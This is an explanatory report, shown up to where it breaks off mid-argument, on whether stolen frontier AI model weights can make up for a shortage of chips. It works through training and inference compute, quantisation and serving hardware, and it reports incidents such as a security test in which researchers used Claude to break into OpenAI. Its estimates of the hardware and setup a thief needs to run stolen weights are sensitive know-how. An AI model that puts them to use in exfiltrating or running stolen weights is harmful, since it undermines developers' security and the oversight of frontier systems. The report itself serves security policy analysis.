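# Can stolen frontier model weights make up for a shortage of computing power?

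## What is being asked, and what evidence is there?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the learned numbers that determine what it can do. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds them by running an enormous amount of calculation on specialised chips, and stores them in a file. Anyone who copies that file gets the finished model without paying for the calculation. But they still need chips to run the model, improve it or build its successor. Good chips are expensive, and chip controls (legal limits on selling advanced AI chips, or access to them) make them even harder for some countries and companies to get. The question is how far a stolen copy could make up for chips the thief lacks.

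The worry is mostly about frontier models, which the American research organisation RAND defines in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

### How training makes weights and inference uses them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, works by doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as tokens, and RAND estimates that there are about four tokens to every three words. Software turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies those by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After many layers, the result is a probability for each token that could come next. The model's architecture is the plan of the layers, which determines what gets multiplied by what. An engineer can remember an architecture but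 not the weights, because a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The developer runs a stretch of real text through the model and compares each prediction with the token that actually followed. The gap is the error. Calculus then gives a slope for every single weight, meaning the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew slightly, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

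new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and programming habits end up in the weights because they help with prediction. The developer then does further training, which is any training that starts from existing weights. This can be fine-tuning, a light adjustment on a few thousand chosen examples, or a long course of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights shift towards whatever scored well.

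Running a trained model is called inference. The user's text passes through the model's layers to produce one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Inference leaves the weights unchanged but uses chip time for every token.

### Four jobs for the same chips

Compute usually means the chips and chip-hours a developer has for training and running models. Developers use it in four ways. They first run many experiments, most of them small, to find out which architecture, data and settings work before committing to a big run. The final training run then occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training after that takes a growing share of compute. The rest goes to inference, which is running the models for paying customers and the developer's own staff.

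The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. These include refining the model for specific tasks and using more computing power while it generates an answer. Stolen weights already contain the results of this refining, but the thief has to supply the computing power for a long, carefully worked answer every time the model is asked a question. If a model owes much of its strength to such answers, stealing its weights therefore gives the thief less than its test scores suggest.

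Weights are also easier to share than chips. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and the owner still has the original. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold, and a thousand groups could each keep a copy without limiting the others' use. But a chip can't be used for training during the time it spends answering questions, and two teams that want the same chip have to take turns or share its capacity.

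### Substitutes or complements?

Two goods are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little without the other. For a commuter, a car and a bus pass are substitutes, while a car and petrol are complements. Someone who steals a car avoids paying for it but still has to buy petrol.

Stolen weights can both replace compute and make it more valuable. They replace the chips that the thief would have needed to train the same model. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and any chips the thief already owns become more valuable because they now have a better model to run. We therefore need to ask separately whether stolen weights replace chips for experiments, the final training run, further training, and inference.

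Much of the writing on weight theft suggests that stolen weights can substitute for computing power. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for government approval of frontier AI, says that for a well-resourced foreign state, getting hold of the weights is "functionally equivalent" to training the model, but saves the state hundreds of millions of dollars. A RAND study names only two other things a thief needs, the architecture and compute for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, called the remaining compute "negligible" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

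Running a stolen model surely costs little for a thief with a few thousand questions, but the cost grows with use. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the total would be a trillion tokens, which at half a cent per thousand would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. On those figures, a country that stole a model and offered it to its whole population would soon spend far more on running it than it had saved by stealing it. Prices have changed since 2024 and the usage figure is only an illustration, but the total cost would still depend on how much people used the model.

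The argument from cheap tokens has a second gap, because low prices only help a government that can find a seller. A government under chip controls may have a billion dollars to spend on inference and still not find anyone who may lawfully provide it.

### Three kinds of thief

How much stolen weights help depends a great deal on who has them. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the resources and skill behind their hacking operations, and Bengio and colleagues describe a range from amateur hackers to nation-states. Both scales measure who could get the weights. But whether the weights can make up for a shortage of chips depends on what the thief owns and wants, so this report distinguishes three kinds of thief on that basis.

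A criminal or terrorist group has few chips and is unlikely to get many more. It wants to make money or commit one act of serious harm, and it may need the model only briefly.

A small state has a budget, an intelligence service and perhaps a modest data centre, but no domestic developer near the frontier. It would probably use stolen weights for espionage, cyber operations and surveillance. These activities go on for years and can use a lot of inference without reaching the scale of a commercial service.

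Another possible user of stolen weights is a large state with a restricted chip supply, most obviously China today. Such a state already has capable developers and many chips, though fewer than it wants and often worse ones. It would like to run a stolen model across its economy and armed forces, and to build the next model itself. All four uses of compute matter to it, whereas the criminal group may care only about inference.

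Nevo made a similar distinction when Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo thought newer models would limit the value of the theft in a strategic contest between countries, although it might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But someone who wants to use a model for "something terrible" loses nothing when its developer releases a better one a few months later.

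### What is on record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. There have been several related events, which people reading only the headlines could easily mistake for weight theft.

The closest cases are leaks. RAND counts one clear leak of a then-leading model and a second, debatable one. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already given its model to outside researchers when someone put it online. These leaks show that nobody can recall a file once it is out, but they reveal little about what a state would do with a secret copy, because everyone got the file at the same time.

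Other incidents involved trade secrets or code rather than weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the US Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the arrest of a Chinese national in California over AI trade secrets taken from Google. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI in a security test and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code and trade secrets can contain algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well. A thief with that knowledge gets more out of each chip but still has to train the model.

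Unauthorised use of a model differs from theft of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to models that run on the developer's machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks and for about two of them included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The contractors took no weights, and they needed no chips of their own because the models ran on Anthropic's. But Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Someone who steals weights has to find chips to run them on, but the developer cannot then cut off access.

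The record may not stay empty. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 on weight security, the measures that stop weights from being copied out of a developer's control. Assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels, which may be enough against criminals but falls short against skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story. The objection may well affect the exact rating, but it does little to show that Anthropic could stop skilled government hackers. Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already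 said that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

If this is roughly accurate, the large state is the most likely of the three to steal weights itself. A criminal group would more likely get them from a leak, an insider or a government that passed them on, and so might some small states.

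The lack of a confirmed case is also not strong evidence that no theft has happened. Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds operation, an intrusion into US government departments and large companies that began in 2019 and that analysts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had an estimated 14 months of undetected access, and the public still does not fully know what they copied. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company it stole them from might not know or might prefer not to disclose it.

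The evidence on what a thief could do is therefore indirect. Arithmetic about chips, memory and tokens is the firmest part, since it holds whatever the thief intends. Developers with strong models but too few chips are in a position close to a thief's. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, a definition ORF Middle East also uses. Both these models and the leaks let outsiders observe what people manage to do with a capable model's weights. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers a further comparison. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have named six China-based firms that they say distilled American models on a large scale. Economic theory helps explain how far one input can replace another. Written scenarios,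 such as the one in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) in which a nation-state steals a powerful model from an American developer, help in working out what a government would need to know in such a case, but their outcomes are invented.

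## How much computing does a stolen copy save?

The final training run is the most obvious computing a thief saves, and this is a large part of why RAND chose to study weights rather than some other part of an AI system. Producing a frontier model takes compute, training data and many improvements to the training algorithms. RAND puts the compute for GPT-4 at thousands of chip-years, and the model's training data is rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. The weights are the product of all three, and a thief gets them without having to gather the compute, data and algorithms needed to produce them.

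Stealing a model saves more than the cost of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and spending in AI, found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. A thief therefore also avoids staff costs that can be about as large as the hardware costs. Nevo likewise argues that the usual figure of hundreds of millions of dollars leaves out talent and infrastructure, and that the real saving is probably much higher.

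*Certified Safe* claims that having a model's weights is equivalent to having trained it, and adds that a thief need not wait for a release. The weights exist as soon as training ends, so a thief could have a model that the developer's customers have never seen. The equivalence is close to right for someone who wants to use the model as it is, and we can estimate how much compute the stolen copy saves.

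### A worked example

Frontier developers rarely publish the numbers this calculation needs, so this example uses a hypothetical model with 8 trillion parameters (individual weights), trained on 50 trillion tokens. Only 200 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, because much of the model consists of small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The thief has 100 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A small state or an unusually rich criminal group could acquire that many.

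Engineers count calculation in FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute estimates training compute, sets out a simple rule. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the slopes afterwards takes about twice as much calculation, so another 4. The total is 6 FLOP per active parameter for every training token:

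training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the example model:

6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Anyone who put in all 8 trillion parameters would get an answer 40 times too high.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% of the peak as typical for large training runs. At 40%, the thief's cluster manages:

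100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing 6 × 10²⁵ by 4 × 10¹⁶ gives 1.5 billion seconds, or about 48 years.

The length of the run depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed actually achieved. At 50% the run takes 38 years, and at 30% it takes 63. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. On a hundred H800s, the run would take between 54 and 127 years.

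Even the 48-year estimate is optimistic, because the cluster could not hold the training run in memory. Training has to store each parameter along with its gradient and some running averages, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The example model would need about 128 terabytes, but a hundred H100s with 80 gigabytes each have only 8 terabytes in total.

The run takes about 42 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the run would cost roughly $60–125 million. A developer with 20,000 H100s would finish it in just under three months.

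These figures cover only the first stage of training, on existing text. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, and it uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write out many attempts before they can be scored. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 20% or less for this stage. Suppose the developer of the example model used another 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, a sixth of the amount used in the first stage, at 10% utilisation. The thief's cluster would need a further 32 years to do the same. A stolen copy therefore saves more as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

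### How the example compares with real models

The largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly eight times as much as the example. Other developers may have used more without publishing anything. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that has continued, the biggest runs of late 2026 are several times the size of Grok 4's.

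But a leading model doesn't have to come from a record-size training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT were each about a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5, after many people found the big GPT-4.5 disappointing. The table applies the same arithmetic to all three sizes.

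| Training run | FLOP | Time on 100 H100s | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 48 years | $60–125 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 400 years | $0.5–1 billion |
| GPT-5, had it followed the old pattern | 10²⁷ | about 800 years | $1–2 billion |

Every row assumes 40% utilisation throughout, so the table understates the cost of any model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

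These costs are in line with published estimates. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Those figures spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life instead of using rents, so they are unlikely to match the costs here exactly. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At the time it estimated that costs were growing 2.4 times a year. It now estimates 3.5 times, so the forecast may well come true.

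All the compute estimates for real models are imprecise. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI infers the compute from second-hand reports, and it gives a margin of error of about 31 times in either direction for its least certain category, which includes GPT-4. The conclusion for a small thief holds even with an error that large, because if the example model had needed 31 times less compute, training it would still occupy all hundred chips for a year and a half.

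### A saving that cannot be spent

Stolen weights are still much less flexible than chip time. With 42 million chip-hours, a government could train a model on its own languages and secret data, or run a model it already had. A stolen model that took 42 million chip-hours to train was built for its developer's needs, and the thief cannot turn it back into chip time. If the thief wants a model that designs proteins and the stolen one writes software, most of the supposed saving is irrelevant.

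Stealing a model also saves the computing needed to train it only once. A second copy of the same model saves nothing more, and the weights of a rival developer's similar model probably add little. When the next generation comes out, the thief has to steal again or use its own computing power to train a comparable model.

How much the theft saves in practice depends on what the thief would otherwise have done. A criminal group would never have spent $100 million on a training run, so in its case the 48 years measure how far out of reach the model was. The theft gives the group an ability that no realistic number of chips would have given it. *Certified Safe* and RAND are both right about this case.

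A large state that could set aside 100,000 H100s for one run could train the example model in about 17 days. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle do it in 28 hours, although keeping that many chips at 40% utilisation on one job would be very hard. Stolen weights therefore save the most time for thieves with the fewest chips, but those thieves also have the least hardware to run the model on.

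Seventeen days is too low an estimate of what the large state gains, because the developer also needed experiments to find out how to make the run succeed. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs took only about 10–23% of spending on research and development compute. The stolen model benefits from those experiments, but the state does not get their results.

One training run also costs little compared with a frontier developer's total spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, enough for more than thirty runs like the example. Epoch AI, which takes that figure from The Information, treats it as covering research as well as final runs. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, including serving customers.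 That is more than $100 million a day, or about the cost of the example model's entire training run. A state that wants to compete with such a company would save a real sum by stealing one model, but would still be far from matching the company's resources.

### What the file contains and what it lacks

A weight file is a series of grids of numbers, usually with a name and dimensions for each grid. An engineer can work out much of the architecture from these, such as the number of layers and their width. Other details may be missing, such as how many experts each token passes through or which mathematical function is applied between layers. Developers often keep these settings in a small separate file. The tokeniser, the software that turns text into tokens and back, is usually separate too.

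| Part | In the weight file? | What a thief does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | Has to train a model from scratch |
| Architecture | Mostly | Infers the rest, or gets it from code or staff |
| Tokeniser | Often not | Has to find or reconstruct it |
| Serving software | No | Adapts free software made for open-weight models |
| Tools around the model | No | Builds them or adapts free ones |
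| Training data | No | Can run the model anyway |
| Training methods | No | Can run the model anyway |

Serving software divides a model among many chips and lets it answer many people at once. Free programs such as vLLM do this well for published models. A developer's own software may be faster, and a thief without it would then get fewer answers from each chip. The developer's software may also depend on particular hardware. Google runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and a thief with Nvidia chips would have to rewrite parts of the code.

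The tools around a model let it search the web, run the programs it writes or keep notes during a long task. Without them, a coding agent can only suggest changes for a person to try. But the tools are ordinary software, and a competent team can build a usable set in far less time than it would take to train the model. The thief may still have to experiment for a while before the model performs as well as it did for its developer.

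Data and training methods matter to a thief who wants to do more than use the model as it is. RAND notes that developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief could collect much of the same data. The methods are harder to replace, and a thief without them would have to rediscover many of them to build a successor.

The claim of equivalence in *Certified Safe* therefore needs a limit. A developer that has just trained a model also has the data, the training code, saved copies from earlier stages of the run and staff who remember what went wrong. These matter little to someone who wants to use the model right away, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to build a better one.

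### Could a thief get a bare file to work?

Experts disagree about how much trouble the missing parts would cause. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Nevo thinks this is not always fully possible and that the thief would need some knowledge of machine learning, but he calls such obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

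Sceptics consider the theft of an unreleased model with no public documentation. If its developer used well-known designs, a skilled team could probably get it running in months. But if the architecture contains several unpublished inventions, the team has to guess each of them, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Guesses about how long the work would take range from months to so many years that the theft would be pointless. Even a well-documented model can be hard to run. Google released its Gemma models with a paper describing how they worked, but the accompanying code had faults, and getting the models to run properly took a fair amount of work.

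Small mistakes could be worse for the thief than large ones. A badly wrong guess produces gibberish, so the team knows to try something else. A slightly wrong guess might produce a model that writes fluently but reasons less well than the original, and the team could mistake this for the model's true level. If the developer already sells access to the model, the team could check by asking both versions the same questions, but with an unreleased model they would have nothing to compare their copy with.

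The usual reply to the sceptics is that a thief who can reach the weights can probably take the code as well. RAND's comparison of the two supports this, because it suggests that a model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights. The architecture is small enough to remember, and far more people need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently. Developers can also put weights behind interfaces that let staff use a model without copying it, which is much harder to do with a design that people have to read and discuss. In the Hacktron AI test of September 2026, the researchers reached private OpenAI code, but there was no report that they had reached weights.

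This reply seems convincing when a government breaks into a developer's network itself. It is weaker when a criminal group buys or downloads a file from someone else and can't get into the network to retrieve the missing pieces. But a leaked frontier model would attract thousands of capable programmers, and only one of them would have to get it working and publish the instructions.

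## How many chips does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

To run a working copy, a thief needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory. Beyond that minimum, speed determines how much useful work the thief can get out of the model in a day.

### Fitting the model into memory

A chip can only multiply by a weight it has fetched from memory, so the whole model has to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. At one byte per parameter, the 8 trillion parameters of the example model take up 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes:

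8,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 100 chips

A cluster with only enough memory to hold the weights couldn't run the model, because inference needs working memory too. As the model reads and writes, each layer saves some intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and with the number of people or agents using the model at once.

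The usual remedy is quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. One byte can represent 256 values and half a byte only 16, but each small block of weights has its own scaling factor, which spreads those values over the block's range. At half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up 4 terabytes and would fit on 50 chips. A thief with 100 chips would have another 4 terabytes for the cache.

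Careful quantisation can leave a model's performance almost unchanged. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to a one-byte integer format that suits Huawei's chips. They searched for the scaling factors that gave the smallest error, kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision and did no further training. The converted model scored 71.7% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.8% for DeepSeek's official version, and 79% against 78% on a mathematics competition. The two versions also scored similarly on the other 14 tests.

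Half a byte per parameter leaves much less room for error, but some developers now build their models for it. According to LMSYS (2026), a research group that works on free software for serving models, DeepSeek-V4 comes with its experts already in a half-byte format. A thief who stole a model like that would lose no quality to rounding. If the stolen file used one or two bytes per parameter, the thief would have to round the parameters to half a byte, and might not notice that the model had become slightly worse at reasoning.

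If 1,000 agents share 4 terabytes of spare memory, each gets only 4 gigabytes. If each token takes 100 kilobytes of cache, an agent can hold about 40,000 tokens, or some 30,000 words, which is enough for a long report but not for a large program's source code. The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's architecture, which the thief inherits from the developer. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that the previous version did, and a similar saving would let each agent hold 400,000 tokens.

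### From chips to tokens per second

Without the slope calculations of training, each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6, so the example model needs:

2 × 200 billion = 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed in inference than in training. At 20% utilisation, the hundred H100s manage 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ = 50,000 tokens per second

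That would be enough for 1,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each, or 4.3 billion tokens a day in total. The same cluster would have taken 48 years to train the model.

Utilisation is low because the chips spend so much time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, each of the hundred chips holds 40 gigabytes of the model and needs 12 milliseconds to read it through once. When all 1,000 agents generate a token at the same time, the tokens go to different experts and together use practically every expert in the model, so the chips have to read all of it. The arithmetic for those 1,000 tokens would take only 4 milliseconds at peak speed. At 50 tokens a second per agent, there are 20 milliseconds for each token, and 4 out of 20 is the 20% in the calculation.

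At one byte per parameter, just reading the weights would take 24 milliseconds per token, so no agent could reach 50 tokens a second by this method. Lower precision therefore makes the model faster as well as smaller.

Serving many agents together is more efficient because the chips read the weights once for all of them. A single agent needs 200 billion weights for each token, so the chips must read 100 gigabytes. With 1,000 agents working in step, the chips read only 4 gigabytes per token. A thief running a single conversation would use the hardware very inefficiently, although that may not matter to someone with only one job to do.

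The thief can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights. When the guesses are right, one pass yields several tokens. However, the small model has to imitate the large one closely, and a thief who did not also steal such a model would have to train one.

### What real services achieve

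Few developers reveal how fast their chips serve customers, but DeepSeek did in early 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces the figures for one day. Each server that generated answers had eight H800 chips and produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or about 1,850 per chip.

That leaves out the chips that process customers' questions and documents. DeepSeek put the cost of the whole service at $87,072 for the day, at $2 per chip-hour, which implies an average of about 1,800 chips. Those chips processed 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion repeats whose results DeepSeek had saved, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The whole service therefore generated only about 1,070 tokens a second per chip.

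The model has 37 billion active parameters. If we count the output tokens and the 266 billion input tokens that the chips had to process afresh, the service ran at about 20% of the peak speed used in the calculation above. So 20% is a sound assumption for a skilled operator, but it covers input as well as output. Only about two-fifths of these tokens were output. With the same mix, about 20,000 of the thief's 50,000 tokens a second would be output.

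Huawei's hardware runs the same model surprisingly well. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 output tokens a second per Ascend 910 chip, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for the H800 and slightly less than a published result for the H100. A second Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports 2,400. Both figures come from Huawei's own tests of a product it sells. The tests used more than 140 chips connected by very fast links, which a thief with a mixed collection of hardware would not have.

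The next table uses active parameter counts to scale the measured speeds to the example model. The last row uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. It ran on H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with plenty of memory bandwidth but little computing power. The figures come from LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026).

| Hardware and test | Measured output per chip, tokens a second | Example model on 100 such chips |
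|---|---|---|
| H100, writing only | 2,172 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910, writing only | 1,943 | 36,000 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service, writing only | 1,850 | 34,000 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service, reading included | 1,070 | 20,000 |
| H20, writing only | 703 | 17,000 |

Every number in the last column is probably too high, because the example model has 12 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and leaves much less memory for the cache. Users in all the tests also got only about 20 tokens a second each, not 50. The thief would more realistically get a thousand agents at 20 tokens a second, which is still much faster than anyone types.

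The faster each agent runs, the fewer agents the same chips can support. Zuo and colleagues found that when they cut the time per token from about 49 to 25 milliseconds, output per chip halved. At 15 milliseconds it fell to 538 tokens a second, little more than a quarter of the original. Long texts also reduce output. On the H20s, output per chip dropped from 703 tokens a second with texts of about 4,000 tokens to 177 with texts of a million. In a faster arrangement on a single eight-chip server, LMSYS had room for only one million-token text at a time. An agent that has to keep a large program in memory might therefore take up the space of dozens that answer short questions.

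### Older and mismatched chips

A thief under chip controls may have to use old or weak hardware. How much this matters depends on how many agents the thief wants to run.

Computing power matters little when a model serves one user at a time. The B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, has about 46 times the computing power of the H20 but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. When LMSYS compared the two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best speed for a single user was 384 tokens a second on the B300 and 271 on the H20, a ratio of 1.42. LMSYS had tuned its software for the H20, which may have narrowed the gap, but the result is what we would expect if the chips spend most of their time reading weights. Ranking chips by FLOP per second alone would badly underrate the H20 for serving a single user. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a new index that compares inference hardware by memory and the links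 between chips as well as by computing power.

When a model serves many users, the newest hardware costs far less per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB300 NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips share very fast connections. At the slowest of three reply speeds, a million tokens cost $1.20 on H100s and 8 cents on the rack. At the fastest, they cost $13.92 and 29 cents. The H100s cost 15 to 49 times as much per token, even though each H100 cost half as much per hour as a chip in the rack.

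Part of this gap comes from how the chips connect. H100s usually come in servers of eight, with fast links inside each server and slower ones between servers. Each server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the example model would need at least seven. Nesov, an independent commentator on AI hardware, argues that models with several trillion parameters need several terabytes of memory within each fast-linked group to run efficiently. By that standard, each of the thief's servers has too little memory to run the model efficiently, while a single GB300 rack, with about 20 terabytes, would have enough.

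More servers can make up for some of this. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements in which adding servers to one installation raised the output of every server. Each chip then holds fewer experts and has more room for users. But in some of the H20 tests, groups of 16 chips produced 4–20% more per chip than groups of 32, because less data had to travel between servers. The larger groups could handle twice as many long texts, though.

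Software may matter as much as any of this. With short texts, LMSYS raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens a second by improving only the software. H20s and H100s can't calculate directly in half-byte numbers, but the team's software still saved memory by storing the experts in that format and doing the arithmetic at one byte. However, LMSYS worked on an openly documented model. When DeepSeek launched V4, Huawei declared its whole line of large Ascend systems "fully adapted" to the model and credited close collaboration between the two companies before the release, the South China Morning Post reported. A thief can't ask the developer for that kind of help, and might run the stolen model at half speed or less for months.

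### What the chips cost

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, roughly estimated that running a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos would take on the order of 100 H100s and $10,000 a day if its weights were public. He warned that it might run very slowly. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so Lambert assumed 8 trillion parameters. He started from outside estimates of 3–5 trillion for the leading models of the time, noted that Mythos cost five times as much to use as Claude Opus, and guessed that it was about twice as big. He asked readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth.

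The estimate agrees with the memory calculation, but that agreement is not evidence that Mythos has 8 trillion parameters. If it has half as many, half as many chips would be enough to run it.

Renting the cluster would now cost somewhat less than Lambert thought. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November 2026, or about $7,100 a day for a hundred. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, so a customer with no bargaining power might pay closer to $8,500. At $7,100 a day and 20,000 output tokens a second, a million output tokens cost about $4. RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5 per million, has held up well, even for a model probably much larger than those RAND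 had in mind.

Newer chips cost more per hour, but the thief needs fewer of them. The table shows the smallest number of eight-chip servers that can hold the example model at half a byte per parameter, with a few hundred gigabytes to spare.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Rent per day, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 56 | $4,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 32 | $5,300 |
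| B200 | 180 GB | 24 | $5,500 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 16 | $4,200 |

Sixteen chips of one kind, which would fit in two servers, may do the same work as 56 of another. It is therefore hard to tell from the number of chips alone whether someone can run a frontier model.

Lambert used his estimate to argue that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. That is surely true of hobbyists, but a successful criminal group or almost any government could pay the roughly $100,000 that two weeks on the full hundred chips would cost. Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, H100s without a fixed contract were sold out from February to April 2026, and longer contracts typically require a quarter of the money in advance. A large rental also leaves records with the provider, which a state can avoid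 by using its own chips.

### Ord's argument that stolen weights may be worth less

The calculation so far assumes that an answer takes a fixed amount of computation. But a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it usually does better when it writes more. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens the case for stealing weights.

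Ord began with reports from late 2024 that training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. At about the same time, OpenAI introduced o1, a model whose mathematics scores rose steadily as it used more computing power on each problem. Ord considered what would happen if training compute stayed at GPT-4's level while developers used 100 times as much inference compute on each task. Models would keep improving, but the gains would come from the extra inference rather than the weights. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved, and would still have to pay for the hundredfold inference on every task.

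How much training is a given amount of inference worth? Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as three to ten times as much training compute. He proposes a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

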